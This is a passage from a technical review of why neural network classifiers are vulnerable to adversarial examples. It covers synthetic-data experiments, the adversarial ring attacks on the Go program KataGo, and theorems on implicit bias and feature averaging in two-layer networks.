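Here $\mu$ is the image at the centre of the patch, $z$ is a list of random numbers (10 for faces, 6 for digits), $A$ turns these numbers into changes to the image, and $\eta$ is a little random noise in each pixel. The generated images are blurry but fairly close to real photographs. Convolutional networks trained on the generated faces and tested on real ones were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces.

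Richardson and Weiss proved that the Bayes classifier for such data can be robust or fragile, depending on a kind of symmetry between the classes.

In the symmetric case, all patches have the same noise level $\sigma$ and the same amounts of variation along their own directions. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between patches of different classes, with each patch extended into an infinite flat surface. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the Bayes classifier is robust to every perturbation smaller than $D/2$ on almost all images. It then picks the class with the nearest patch, so Yang and colleagues' argument about separated classes applies regardless of the number of pixels.

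In the asymmetric case, one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies in every direction. As the smaller variation approaches zero, almost every image in the first class comes arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. For example, suppose two classes differ only in one direction, where both have mean zero but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.5. An image at 0 is 50 times as probable under the narrow class. Beyond 0.028 the wide class is more probable, so a tiny step changes the optimal answer. Richardson and Weiss count this as a successful attack, even though the most probable label also changes, as it does in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

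To test both cases, Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, they set the noise to 0.01 in every patch. In the asymmetric version, they added a component with much larger noise to each class. Fooling the Bayes classifier for "smiling" took a mean L2 change of 3.1 in the symmetric version and 0.8 in the asymmetric one. For these faces, a mean change below 1.5 is almost invisible, while a change of about 3 visibly alters the face.

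They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. The table gives the mean L2 change needed to fool each trained classifier.

| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
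| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks classified 98% to 100% of clean test images correctly on all 15 datasets, but every one was easier to fool than the Bayes classifier, by a factor of about four for faces and about one and a half for digits. Richardson and Weiss tried wider and deeper networks and up to a million freshly generated training images, but neither significantly improved robustness.

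They got the same result on an even simpler task, in which each class consisted of noisy copies of one face. The ideal boundary is then a flat surface halfway between the two faces, and fooling the Bayes classifier requires visibly turning one face into the other. Small perturbations still fooled a convolutional network trained on these images.

A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to separate the classes with the largest possible margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. A linear SVM can draw only flat boundaries, and it was more fragile than the networks. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) compares each input with stored training examples by distance, so its boundary can curve around the data, and it came much closer to the Bayes classifier. Favouring large margins therefore did not help a model that could not represent the right boundary.

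The RBF machines lost clean accuracy on several face tasks, falling to 96% for "smiling" and 86% for "brown hair". When Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, the RBF machines were again more robust, but their clean accuracy was about 7% lower than the networks'. The extra robustness did not always come with lower accuracy, though. On the eyeglasses task and all three digit tasks, the RBF machines classified every clean image correctly and were still more robust than the networks.

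There is also some doubt about how well the attack worked on them. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed eventually, but for "eyeglasses" the RBF machine still classified 22% of the attacked images correctly. The means in the table include only successful attacks. A better attack might find smaller perturbations, although Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the experiments with a stronger standard attack and got similar sizes.

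These results rule out the data distribution as a sufficient explanation, since it permits a robust classifier. They do not separate the effects of the training objective and inductive bias, because an RBF machine differs from a convolutional network in both. Richardson and Weiss came closer to separating them by training the same kind of network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Only one setting produced a robust network, and its clean accuracy was much lower than that of the Bayes classifier or the RBF machine. Changing the objective helped, but the network still did not learn a classifier that was both robust and accurate.

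### Attacks on and off the manifold

In Richardson and Weiss's experiments, all successful attacks left the data manifold, while Gilmer and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only on it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared both kinds of attack on the same network. Their Squiggles dataset consists of images of curves, and the task is to determine whether a curve crosses itself. A list of random numbers determines each curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve and uses them to produce both the exact label and a 60-by-60-pixel image.

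Every step from the random numbers to the image is differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD on the random numbers instead of the pixels. The result is always an image the program could have drawn, and the program can recompute its label. Researchers can therefore use the error-region definition of a successful attack.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million curves without repeating any, a dataset about 55 times the size of ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose with the amount of data, from 89.35% with about 33,000 curves to 97.95% with about 2 million and 98.75% with all 66 million. Of the curves the network still misclassified, 53% were so close to the true boundary that a barely visible change would create or remove a crossing, compared with 6% of all curves.

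The network was still very fragile in pixel space. Under a PGD attack of L2 size 0.15, which is hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%. The attack worked on both easy and hard curves, including those with a large, obvious loop.

Attacks on the manifold did far less damage. Kindermans and Staats tried nine attack sizes, and even the most effective one left accuracy at 94.8%. The budgets for the two kinds of attack are not equivalent, because one limits changes to the curve's parameters and the other limits changes to pixels. But larger budgets did not make the on-manifold attack stronger. Beyond a certain size, the attack usually changed the true label, and the new curve was often easier to classify than the original.

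This may understate the number of errors on the manifold. The attack pushes a curve towards the other class, and once the curve crosses the true boundary, the correct answer changes too. A search for curves where the network's answer differs from the true label might find more errors. Most of the errors the attack found were on curves closer to the boundary than usual, which people also find harder to judge.

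On the spheres, by contrast, almost every point had an error near it on the manifold. In the curve task, one curve can turn into another with the opposite label through a series of possible curves, so the true boundary runs through the manifold, and most errors cluster along it. The two spheres are separate, so neither contains a boundary with hard cases for the network's errors to cluster around.

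### Adding labels around the natural images

If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, training the network on labeled inputs off the manifold should help. Kindermans and Staats did this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training and keeping the original label. The noise has a typical L2 length of 4.8, so an attack of size 0.15 stays well within the region that the training images cover.

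Accuracy under this attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on hard curves, and the perturbations that caused them changed a meaningful part of the image, such as the area around a possible crossing. Most of the effect of these perturbations still came from their off-manifold part. The 92.84% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because it comes from a single PGD attack.

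The implications of these experiments depend on what "complete data and labels" means. With unlimited samples from the natural distribution, the squiggle network became nearly optimal on natural images but remained vulnerable to small changes to those images. This matches Petersen and Zech's case of a Bayes classifier without full coverage. For the spheres, unlimited samples were enough for the quadratic network but not for the ordinary one, even on the manifold.

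The pixel noise in Richardson and Weiss's datasets gives every possible image some probability of appearing. But a million samples will almost never include an image that resembles an attack, because random noise does not line up with the one direction that fools the network.

Noise training partly provides unlimited data in the second sense, a correct label for every possible input. It supplies labels for noisy inputs around each natural image, and the gain of 80 percentage points measures how much of the fragility came from lacking those labels. Like adversarial training, it assumes that the original label remains correct for the changed image, which is reasonable for a curve that people can still see clearly through the noise.

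Noise training protected less well against the larger pixel attack when the image resolution increased. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with images of 120 by 120 pixels, four times as many pixels as before. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%. With noise training, accuracy under a pixel attack of size 0.15 was 96.50%, higher than at the original resolution. At size 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the original resolution. However, an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount has twice the L2 size at the higher resolution.

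Ford and colleagues' formula for errors under noise shows why this happens. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel also has a standard deviation of 0.08 along any single direction in input space, however many pixels there are. A linear model has no errors within a distance of 0.15 of an image only if it misclassifies fewer than 3% of noisy copies of that image. For a distance of 0.30, the error rate must be below about 1 in 11,000. Doubling the image's width and height therefore makes it much harder to reach the required error rate by training on noisy images, even though the noise looks the same to a person.

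Kindermans and Staats argue that the space around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so the amount of data needed to constrain the classifier's answers there can grow too. They do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, and they predict that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples. Noise training has so far been much less effective on real photographs than on squiggles.

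All three artificial tasks have two classes and one label per image, and the networks are small by current standards. Richardson and Weiss's blurred faces also lack most of the fine texture of real photographs, and that texture may contain non-robust features. The tasks can therefore show that networks can be fragile without bad labels or an unsuitable distribution, but they cannot measure how much of the fragility in networks trained on photographs has the same cause.

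### Labels from the rules of Go

The board game Go offers unlimited labelled data for a task that people care about. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, so a program can generate its own training data by playing against itself.

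KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns in this way. For a given position, its neural network estimates the best moves and the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" is how many positions it examines.

The rules of Go give an exact label only to the end of a game. An earlier position gets as its label the result of one continuation between two imperfect players. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, note that programs can solve Go exactly only on small boards and in specially structured endgames.

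In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network during training, but in a game it could only make legal moves. It steers the game over many moves towards a position that KataGo misjudges, which is different from adding a faint pattern to an image.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the computer Go scoring rules. They blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search. Against the unprotected version with 4,096 visits per move, which is far stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At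 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is alive, meaning safe from capture.

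People can learn to exploit this weakness. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The weakness extends to other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

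KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging groups that does not work on rings. The online discussion *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* explains how this could happen. A simple method goes from stone to stone and collects information about liberties. If the group branches like a tree, this works without a record of visited stones. In a ring, the method returns to where it started and may count the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Keeping a record would fix the problem but needs more memory, and training seldom penalises the simpler method because large rings are rare in normal games.

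This is still a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a specific fault. They compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26 but not in earlier layers. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

### Retraining and a different architecture

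After learning of the attack, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, and it learned a slightly different version of the ring attack that worked.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might favour a local method of judging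 groups. In a vision transformer, every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer.

| Version attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions added | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
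| KataGo, December 2023, more ring positions | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further positions added | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo had different amounts of search. More search usually helps the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, the retrained ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version won 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096.

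Retraining KataGo also increased the computing power that Wang and colleagues' adversary needed for each gain in win rate. But attacking still took less computing power overall than defending. The ninth-round adversary had used 26% as much as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one had used less than 5%.

The defences taught KataGo to resist particular attacks better than they taught it the general concept. After nine rounds, it beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, usually by a wide margin. The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the ring's size and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that these differences barely matter to a human player, who defends against all versions in much the same way.

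In the "gift" attack, which does not involve a ring, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, so the failure does not come from missing information about the position.

The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness does not depend on convolution. The transformer played at roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. It also lost 2.5% of its games against Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. A hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which Tseng and colleagues cite, did better than a purely convolutional network on a set of ring positions but remained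 vulnerable. A much deeper transformer might still learn the right concept.

In 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses these networks, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. It gives no results against ring attacks, and given the earlier transformer's losses, the new design alone may not remove the weakness.

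With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining one. A program that plays only against itself encounters only positions that its own style of play produces. If it never tries to capture a large ring, it never learns to defend one, and its games confirm its mistaken estimate. More games of the same kind would not help. Go resembles the two-bit task of Gourdeau and colleagues in this respect, because in that task a wrong rule and the right one agree on every input the learner sees.

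More detailed labels did not fill this gap either. KataGo's network is trained to predict which player will own each point of the board as well as who will win, which gives it much more detailed feedback than a single label per game. Predicting ownership speeds up learning, but the labels come from the same games. If rings are rare in those games, the network can learn little more about them from labels for each point than from the final result.

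Missing positions are a better explanation for why the mistake arose than for why it persisted. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the practice games were against the latest adversary, so KataGo saw many rings and lost when it misjudged them. A person can learn the general lesson from a few such games. KataGo's failure to do so suggests that its architecture or training procedure leads it to learn narrow corrections rather than the general rule. However, each adversary used a narrow range of ring shapes, and nine adversaries may have been too few. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

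## Theorems about untrained and trained networks

A robust and accurate classifier existed for each of Richardson and Weiss's symmetric datasets, but ordinary training of convolutional networks did not find it. Theorems can explain this kind of failure in simplified networks. Some concern untrained networks with random weights. Others show that gradient descent ends at a fragile network even on data for which a robust one provably exists.

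### Networks with random weights

A network gives answers even before training, when its weights are random. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that for several kinds of convolutional network, small perturbations can change these answers in most networks. Earlier theorems of this type, from 2020 onwards, covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer.

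Take a network with one output, whose sign is the answer, and an input $x$ with $c$ values, or channels, at each position. The random weights of the first layer have no preferred direction, so giving $x$ to a random network is like giving a randomly rotated copy of $x$ to a fixed network. Suppose also that the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is odd, so that reversing the sign of the sum reverses the sign of the result. Then reversing $x$ reverses the answer, and each answer applies to half of the rotated copies. By concentration of measure, almost every copy lies close to one with the opposite answer. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, some perturbation no longer than

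$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{c-2}}\,\|x\|$$

changes the network's answer.

A fully connected network with 3,072 inputs is treated as having one position with 3,072 channels. For this network, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that there is an adversarial perturbation no longer than 20% of the input's length. A colour photograph has three channels at each position, and with so few channels the bound exceeds the length of the photograph. Daniely proved a similar result for ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neither proof gives a way to find the perturbation.

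*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that a smaller perturbation is enough and showed how to find it. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the network's answer, and for inputs with few values near zero, the step's length is at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the total number of input values. For $d = 3{,}072$, $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is 1.8% of the input's length. No general guarantee can be much better, because even a random linear model needs a perturbation of this order.

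Their argument needs three facts that each hold with high probability. The output is no larger than some constant $a$, its gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Moving that far along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is enough to reverse its sign. The constants do not grow with $d$, but the length of a typical input does. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, enough channels in every layer, limited growth in channels from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

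These theorems use the prediction-change definition of a successful attack because an untrained network hasn't learned to give correct answers. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the theorems may not apply to trained networks. Daniely and Mehalel's proof depends on the gradient staying almost constant near the input, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients of trained networks changed greatly between an image and its adversarial version. Training can also remove the initial fragility, as it did in Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network. The theorems do show that a trained network could be fragile only because training left some of its initial fragility in place.

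### Small weights and fragile answers

Vardi and colleagues gave the first proof that training itself can favour fragile networks when robust ones exist. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Such a network is usually called a two-layer network, because it has two sets of weights. The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class.

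Many settings of the weights fit the same training data. Earlier theorems had established which ones gradient descent prefers if its steps are very small and the loss is logistic, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle at a candidate solution to this problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

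Training favours the smallest weights that still give every example an output of magnitude at least 1 with the correct sign, though the weights it finds may satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum without being the minimum. In a linear model, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, so they are the most robust choice. Vardi and colleagues showed that they need not be the most robust once the network has a hidden layer.

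The example has $d$ training inputs. Input $i$ is $\sqrt{d}$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half of the inputs are labelled +1 and the rest −1. Two networks each have one hidden unit per coordinate, and each network outputs the sum of the units for the first half of the coordinates minus the sum of the others. Unit $j$ computes $\max(0,\, 2x_j/\sqrt{d} - 1)$ in the first network and $\max(0,\, x_j/\sqrt{d})$ in the second. Both networks output exactly the correct label on every training input, but the second has smaller weights.

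The second network is much easier to fool. With $d = 3{,}072$, an attacker can take a positive input and add 0.07 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to negative inputs. This perturbation, which has length 2.8, makes every negative unit slightly active, and together they move the output from +1 to −1. In the first network, the same change activates no negative unit, because each one stays inactive until its coordinate passes $\sqrt{d}/2$, or 27.7. No perturbation shorter than 27.7 changes that network's answer.

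The general theorem covers only training sets whose inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so there must be fewer examples than dimensions. It also applies only to the training examples. In experiments with randomly labelled points, Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with far more points than dimensions, up to about 32,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. One small perturbation, added to points of one class and subtracted from points of the other, fooled the network on at least 92% of the points. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

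Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by studying clusters of inputs instead of single points. They proved that a network trained on enough examples from $k$ well-separated clusters classifies almost every new input correctly. However, if both classes contain a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes almost all of these classifications. Another two-layer network is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$. With many clusters, the trained network is therefore far less robust than it could be, and adding hidden units does not help.

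The damaging direction depends only on the clusters, so it works on almost every input and on every network that training could produce. This may help to explain why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations also fooled networks trained on separate data. Frei and colleagues note that when clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate, and fooling it takes perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. Richardson and Weiss's RBF machine, which also compares inputs with stored examples, was more robust than their networks.

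### Averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what the fragile network computes. Their data have $k$ clusters, whose centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt{d}$. To generate an input, they pick a centre at random and add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the label gives only the class.

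The Bayes classifier for these data sums $e^{\mu_j \cdot x}$ over each class's clusters and picks the class with the larger total. At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's term is $e^d$ and every other term is 1, so in practice the classifier picks the class of the nearest centre. This classifier is about as robust as any could be, so the data distribution cannot be the reason for a network's fragility.

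Li and colleagues trained a two-layer network in which half of the ReLU units add to the output and half subtract from it. They fixed the output weights and used gradient descent to adjust the rest, starting from values very close to zero.

Each update to a positive unit's weights adds a multiple of every positive training input that activates the unit and subtracts a multiple of every negative input that activates it. Because the initial weights are tiny, the first update outweighs them, and afterwards every positive unit is active on every positive input. The losses on these inputs stay nearly equal, so they contribute about equally to later updates. Since the clusters also contain similar numbers of inputs and the noise mostly cancels, every positive unit ends up with weights close to a multiple of the sum of all positive centres, rather than specialising in one cluster.

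The negative units do the same with the negative centres. Apart from a constant factor, the trained network computes

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{j \in +} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \max\Big(0, \sum_{j \in -} \mu_j \cdot x\Big).$$

Ignoring noise, consider an input at the centre of a positive cluster. The first sum is $d$ and the second is zero. An attacker subtracts a fraction $1/k$ of every positive centre and adds the same fraction of every negative one. If $q$ of the $k$ clusters are negative, the first sum falls to $qd/k$ and the second rises to $qd/k$, so the output is zero and any further step changes the answer. The perturbation consists of $k$ steps at right angles, each of length $\sqrt{d}/k$, so its total length is

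$$\sqrt{k \cdot \frac{d}{k^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so no classifier can be guaranteed correct beyond half that distance, $\sqrt{d/2}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10$, this limit is 39.2, but the averaged network fails at a distance of 17.5. At that failure point, the input still contains 90% of its own centre and 10% of each negative centre.

The random noise in natural inputs almost never has this effect, because its component in the attack's direction has a standard deviation of only 1. The network can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on new inputs and still be vulnerable to the attack.

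The figures of 17.5 and 39.2 describe the idealised case. The theorem requires a dimension at least proportional to $k^{10}$, which would be 10 billion for ten clusters if the unstated constant were 1. It also requires clusters at exact right angles, classes with similar numbers of clusters, small learning steps and tiny initial weights. Its constants are also loose. For classes of equal size, the proof guarantees a successful attack only at $4\sqrt{d/k}$, which is 70 in the example and exceeds the limit for any classifier.

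Simulations suggest that the effect occurs under broader conditions than the proof assumes. With 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, Li and colleagues found averaged weights in networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples. Averaging persisted when the cluster centres were not quite at right angles, and when the longest centre vector was more than twice as long as the shortest. It depended on small learning steps and small initial weights, so it is not a property of gradient descent in general.

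Averaging also seems too weak to explain all the fragility of image classifiers. At most $d$ centres can be at right angles to each other in $d$ dimensions, so the idealised attack is never shorter than 1, or 1.8% of a centre's length when $d = 3{,}072$. Fawzi and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on a quarter of images with perturbations of about 0.02% of an image's length. Averaging in several layers might make a network more vulnerable, but the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

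### A separate label for each cluster

Li and colleagues then trained a similar network to predict the cluster instead of the class. This network has $k$ outputs, each with its own small group of ReLU units. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To recover the class, they compared the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones.

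With the new labels, training raises output $j$ on inputs from cluster $j$ and lowers it on inputs from all other clusters, including those of the same class. Li and colleagues proved that the weights in group $j$ approach a multiple of $\mu_j$ alone, and that the resulting classifier withstands almost every perturbation of size up to $\sqrt{d}/10$. In the idealised case, a sufficiently confident network picks the class of the nearest centre, so its prediction changes only when the perturbation reaches size $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39.2 in the example.

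Separate units would not be enough without the softmax. If the network instead added the outputs for the five positive clusters and subtracted those for the five negative ones, an attacker could remove one sixth of the input's own centre and add one sixth of each negative centre. The positive and negative totals would then both equal 5/6 of the original positive total. This attack has length $\sqrt{d/6}$, or 22.6, not much more than the 17.5 that fools the averaged network. The softmax prevents this attack because its exponentials make five small outputs count for very little compared with one large one. The threshold in Vardi and colleagues' robust network served the same purpose.

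Training on cluster labels does not guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the unit for cluster $j$ has weights equal to $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all centres in its class. At the centre of a positive cluster, the output for that cluster is $2d$, the outputs for the other positive clusters are $d$, and those for the negative clusters are zero. The network therefore classifies almost every input into the correct cluster, and its training loss is close to zero. But all its units share the averaged direction, which an attacker can again exploit. With equal classes and no noise, a perturbation of length $2\sqrt{d/(k+6)}$ is enough to change the answer. This threshold is 27.7 for ten clusters and shrinks as the number of clusters grows, whereas the threshold for the nearest-centre rule stays at 39.2.

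A robust network and a fragile one both fit the cluster labels, but the implicit bias of gradient descent from small weights leads to the robust one. With class labels, the same bias led to a fragile network. More class labels would not have made the network robust, since averaging persisted with 50 times as many examples.

Changing the training objective also improved robustness in simulation. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a wider network on the same data, using only class labels. Training worked best with attacks of length 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39.2. The units partly specialised in single clusters, and the network became much more robust, though slightly less so than the one trained on cluster labels.

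For a test on real images, Li and colleagues turned two ten-class datasets into two-class tasks, splitting MNIST into odd and even digits and CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes. On each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 network on the two classes and another on the original ten. They converted the second network's outputs into a two-class answer and attacked both networks with PGD. On both datasets, the network trained on ten classes had higher robust accuracy than the other as the perturbation budget grew, under both L2 and L-infinity attacks.

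They converted the ten outputs into one score by adding five and subtracting the other five, which is the weaker rule in the idealised example. Combining probabilities might have shown a larger benefit. Training on ten labels still leaves most of the problem unsolved, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers do this and are very fragile.

Li and colleagues also looked for averaging directly. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and retrained the final layers. When the ten classes were merged into two labels, the new units for each label aligned about equally with the average internal representations of its five classes. With all ten labels, each group of units aligned mainly with its own class. This shows that averaging can occur on representations of real images. However, the original ten-label training had probably already sorted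 those representations into clusters, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging occurs when a deep network learns from pixels.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the class labels and changed the hidden units. They replaced ReLU with

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. A unit therefore responds much less to inputs that are only roughly aligned with its weights.

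A small calculation shows why this can prevent averaging. While the weights are still small, training turns a positive unit towards directions in which its total response to the positive clusters is large. With five orthogonal centres of length 1 and a weight vector of length 1, the total response is 1 for any $p$ if the vector points at one centre. If it points at their average, its cosine with each centre is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, so the total is $5 \times 0.45 = 2.2$ with ReLU ($p = 1$) and $5 \times 0.45^3 = 0.45$ with $p = 3$. Training therefore favours the average with ReLU, but a single centre with $p = 3$.

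Min and Vidal analysed two classifiers, one built from average directions and one with a separate unit for each centre and $p \ge 2$. For centres of length 1, they proved that the first starts to fail at perturbations of length about $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the second at about $\sqrt{2}/2$. Scaling the centres to length $\sqrt{d}$ gives thresholds of 17.5 and 39.2, as before.

Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches the first classifier with ReLU and the second with $p$ of at least 3, and their experiments supported this. If $p$ is too large, almost every response is close to zero and training stalls. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. On real datasets, Min and Vidal found that two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks trained with the same data, labels and loss,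 so changing the hidden units was enough to change which solution training found.

### The preference for simple features

The averaged network uses every cluster centre but combines them into an almost linear rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) found a stronger preference for simple rules, in which networks ignore useful features altogether.

In one of their datasets, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which determines the class. The first is simple, since it is at least 0.1 for one class and at most −0.1 for the other. In each of the other 49, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four boundaries. They also rotate the inputs, so no single input value corresponds to one of these coordinates.

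Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of coordinates between examples to measure which coordinates a trained network used. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance, whereas shuffling the other 49 had essentially no effect. An attacker could therefore fool the network by changing the simple coordinate alone, even though the others still indicated the original class. A boundary that used all 50 coordinates would lie farther from the data.

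They found the same pattern with images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. The networks preferred the simpler feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In a version of the 50-coordinate data, the simple coordinate was uninformative for 10% of inputs, which limited any rule based on it to 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it, although the other coordinates would have allowed 100%.

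Shah and colleagues proved the effect for a small version of their data and a network with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition and proof for such networks. It is less clear how much the effect explains fragility on photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph or a measure of how simple each one is.

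Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made Shah and colleagues' networks use the complex features, but in Li and colleagues' simulation, adversarial training led units to specialise in separate clusters. The difference may be because Li and colleagues' clusters are all equally easy to detect, so the network only has to stop merging them. In Shah and colleagues' data, the network would have to learn a more complicated rule to use features that aren't necessary for classifying the training examples.

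## Experiments that alter the labels or features of image data

The theorems and synthetic tasks above use features that researchers chose. In other experiments, researchers edit a real dataset, train an ordinary network on it and test the network on unedited images. If robustness changes when only the training data have changed, the data must be part of the cause.

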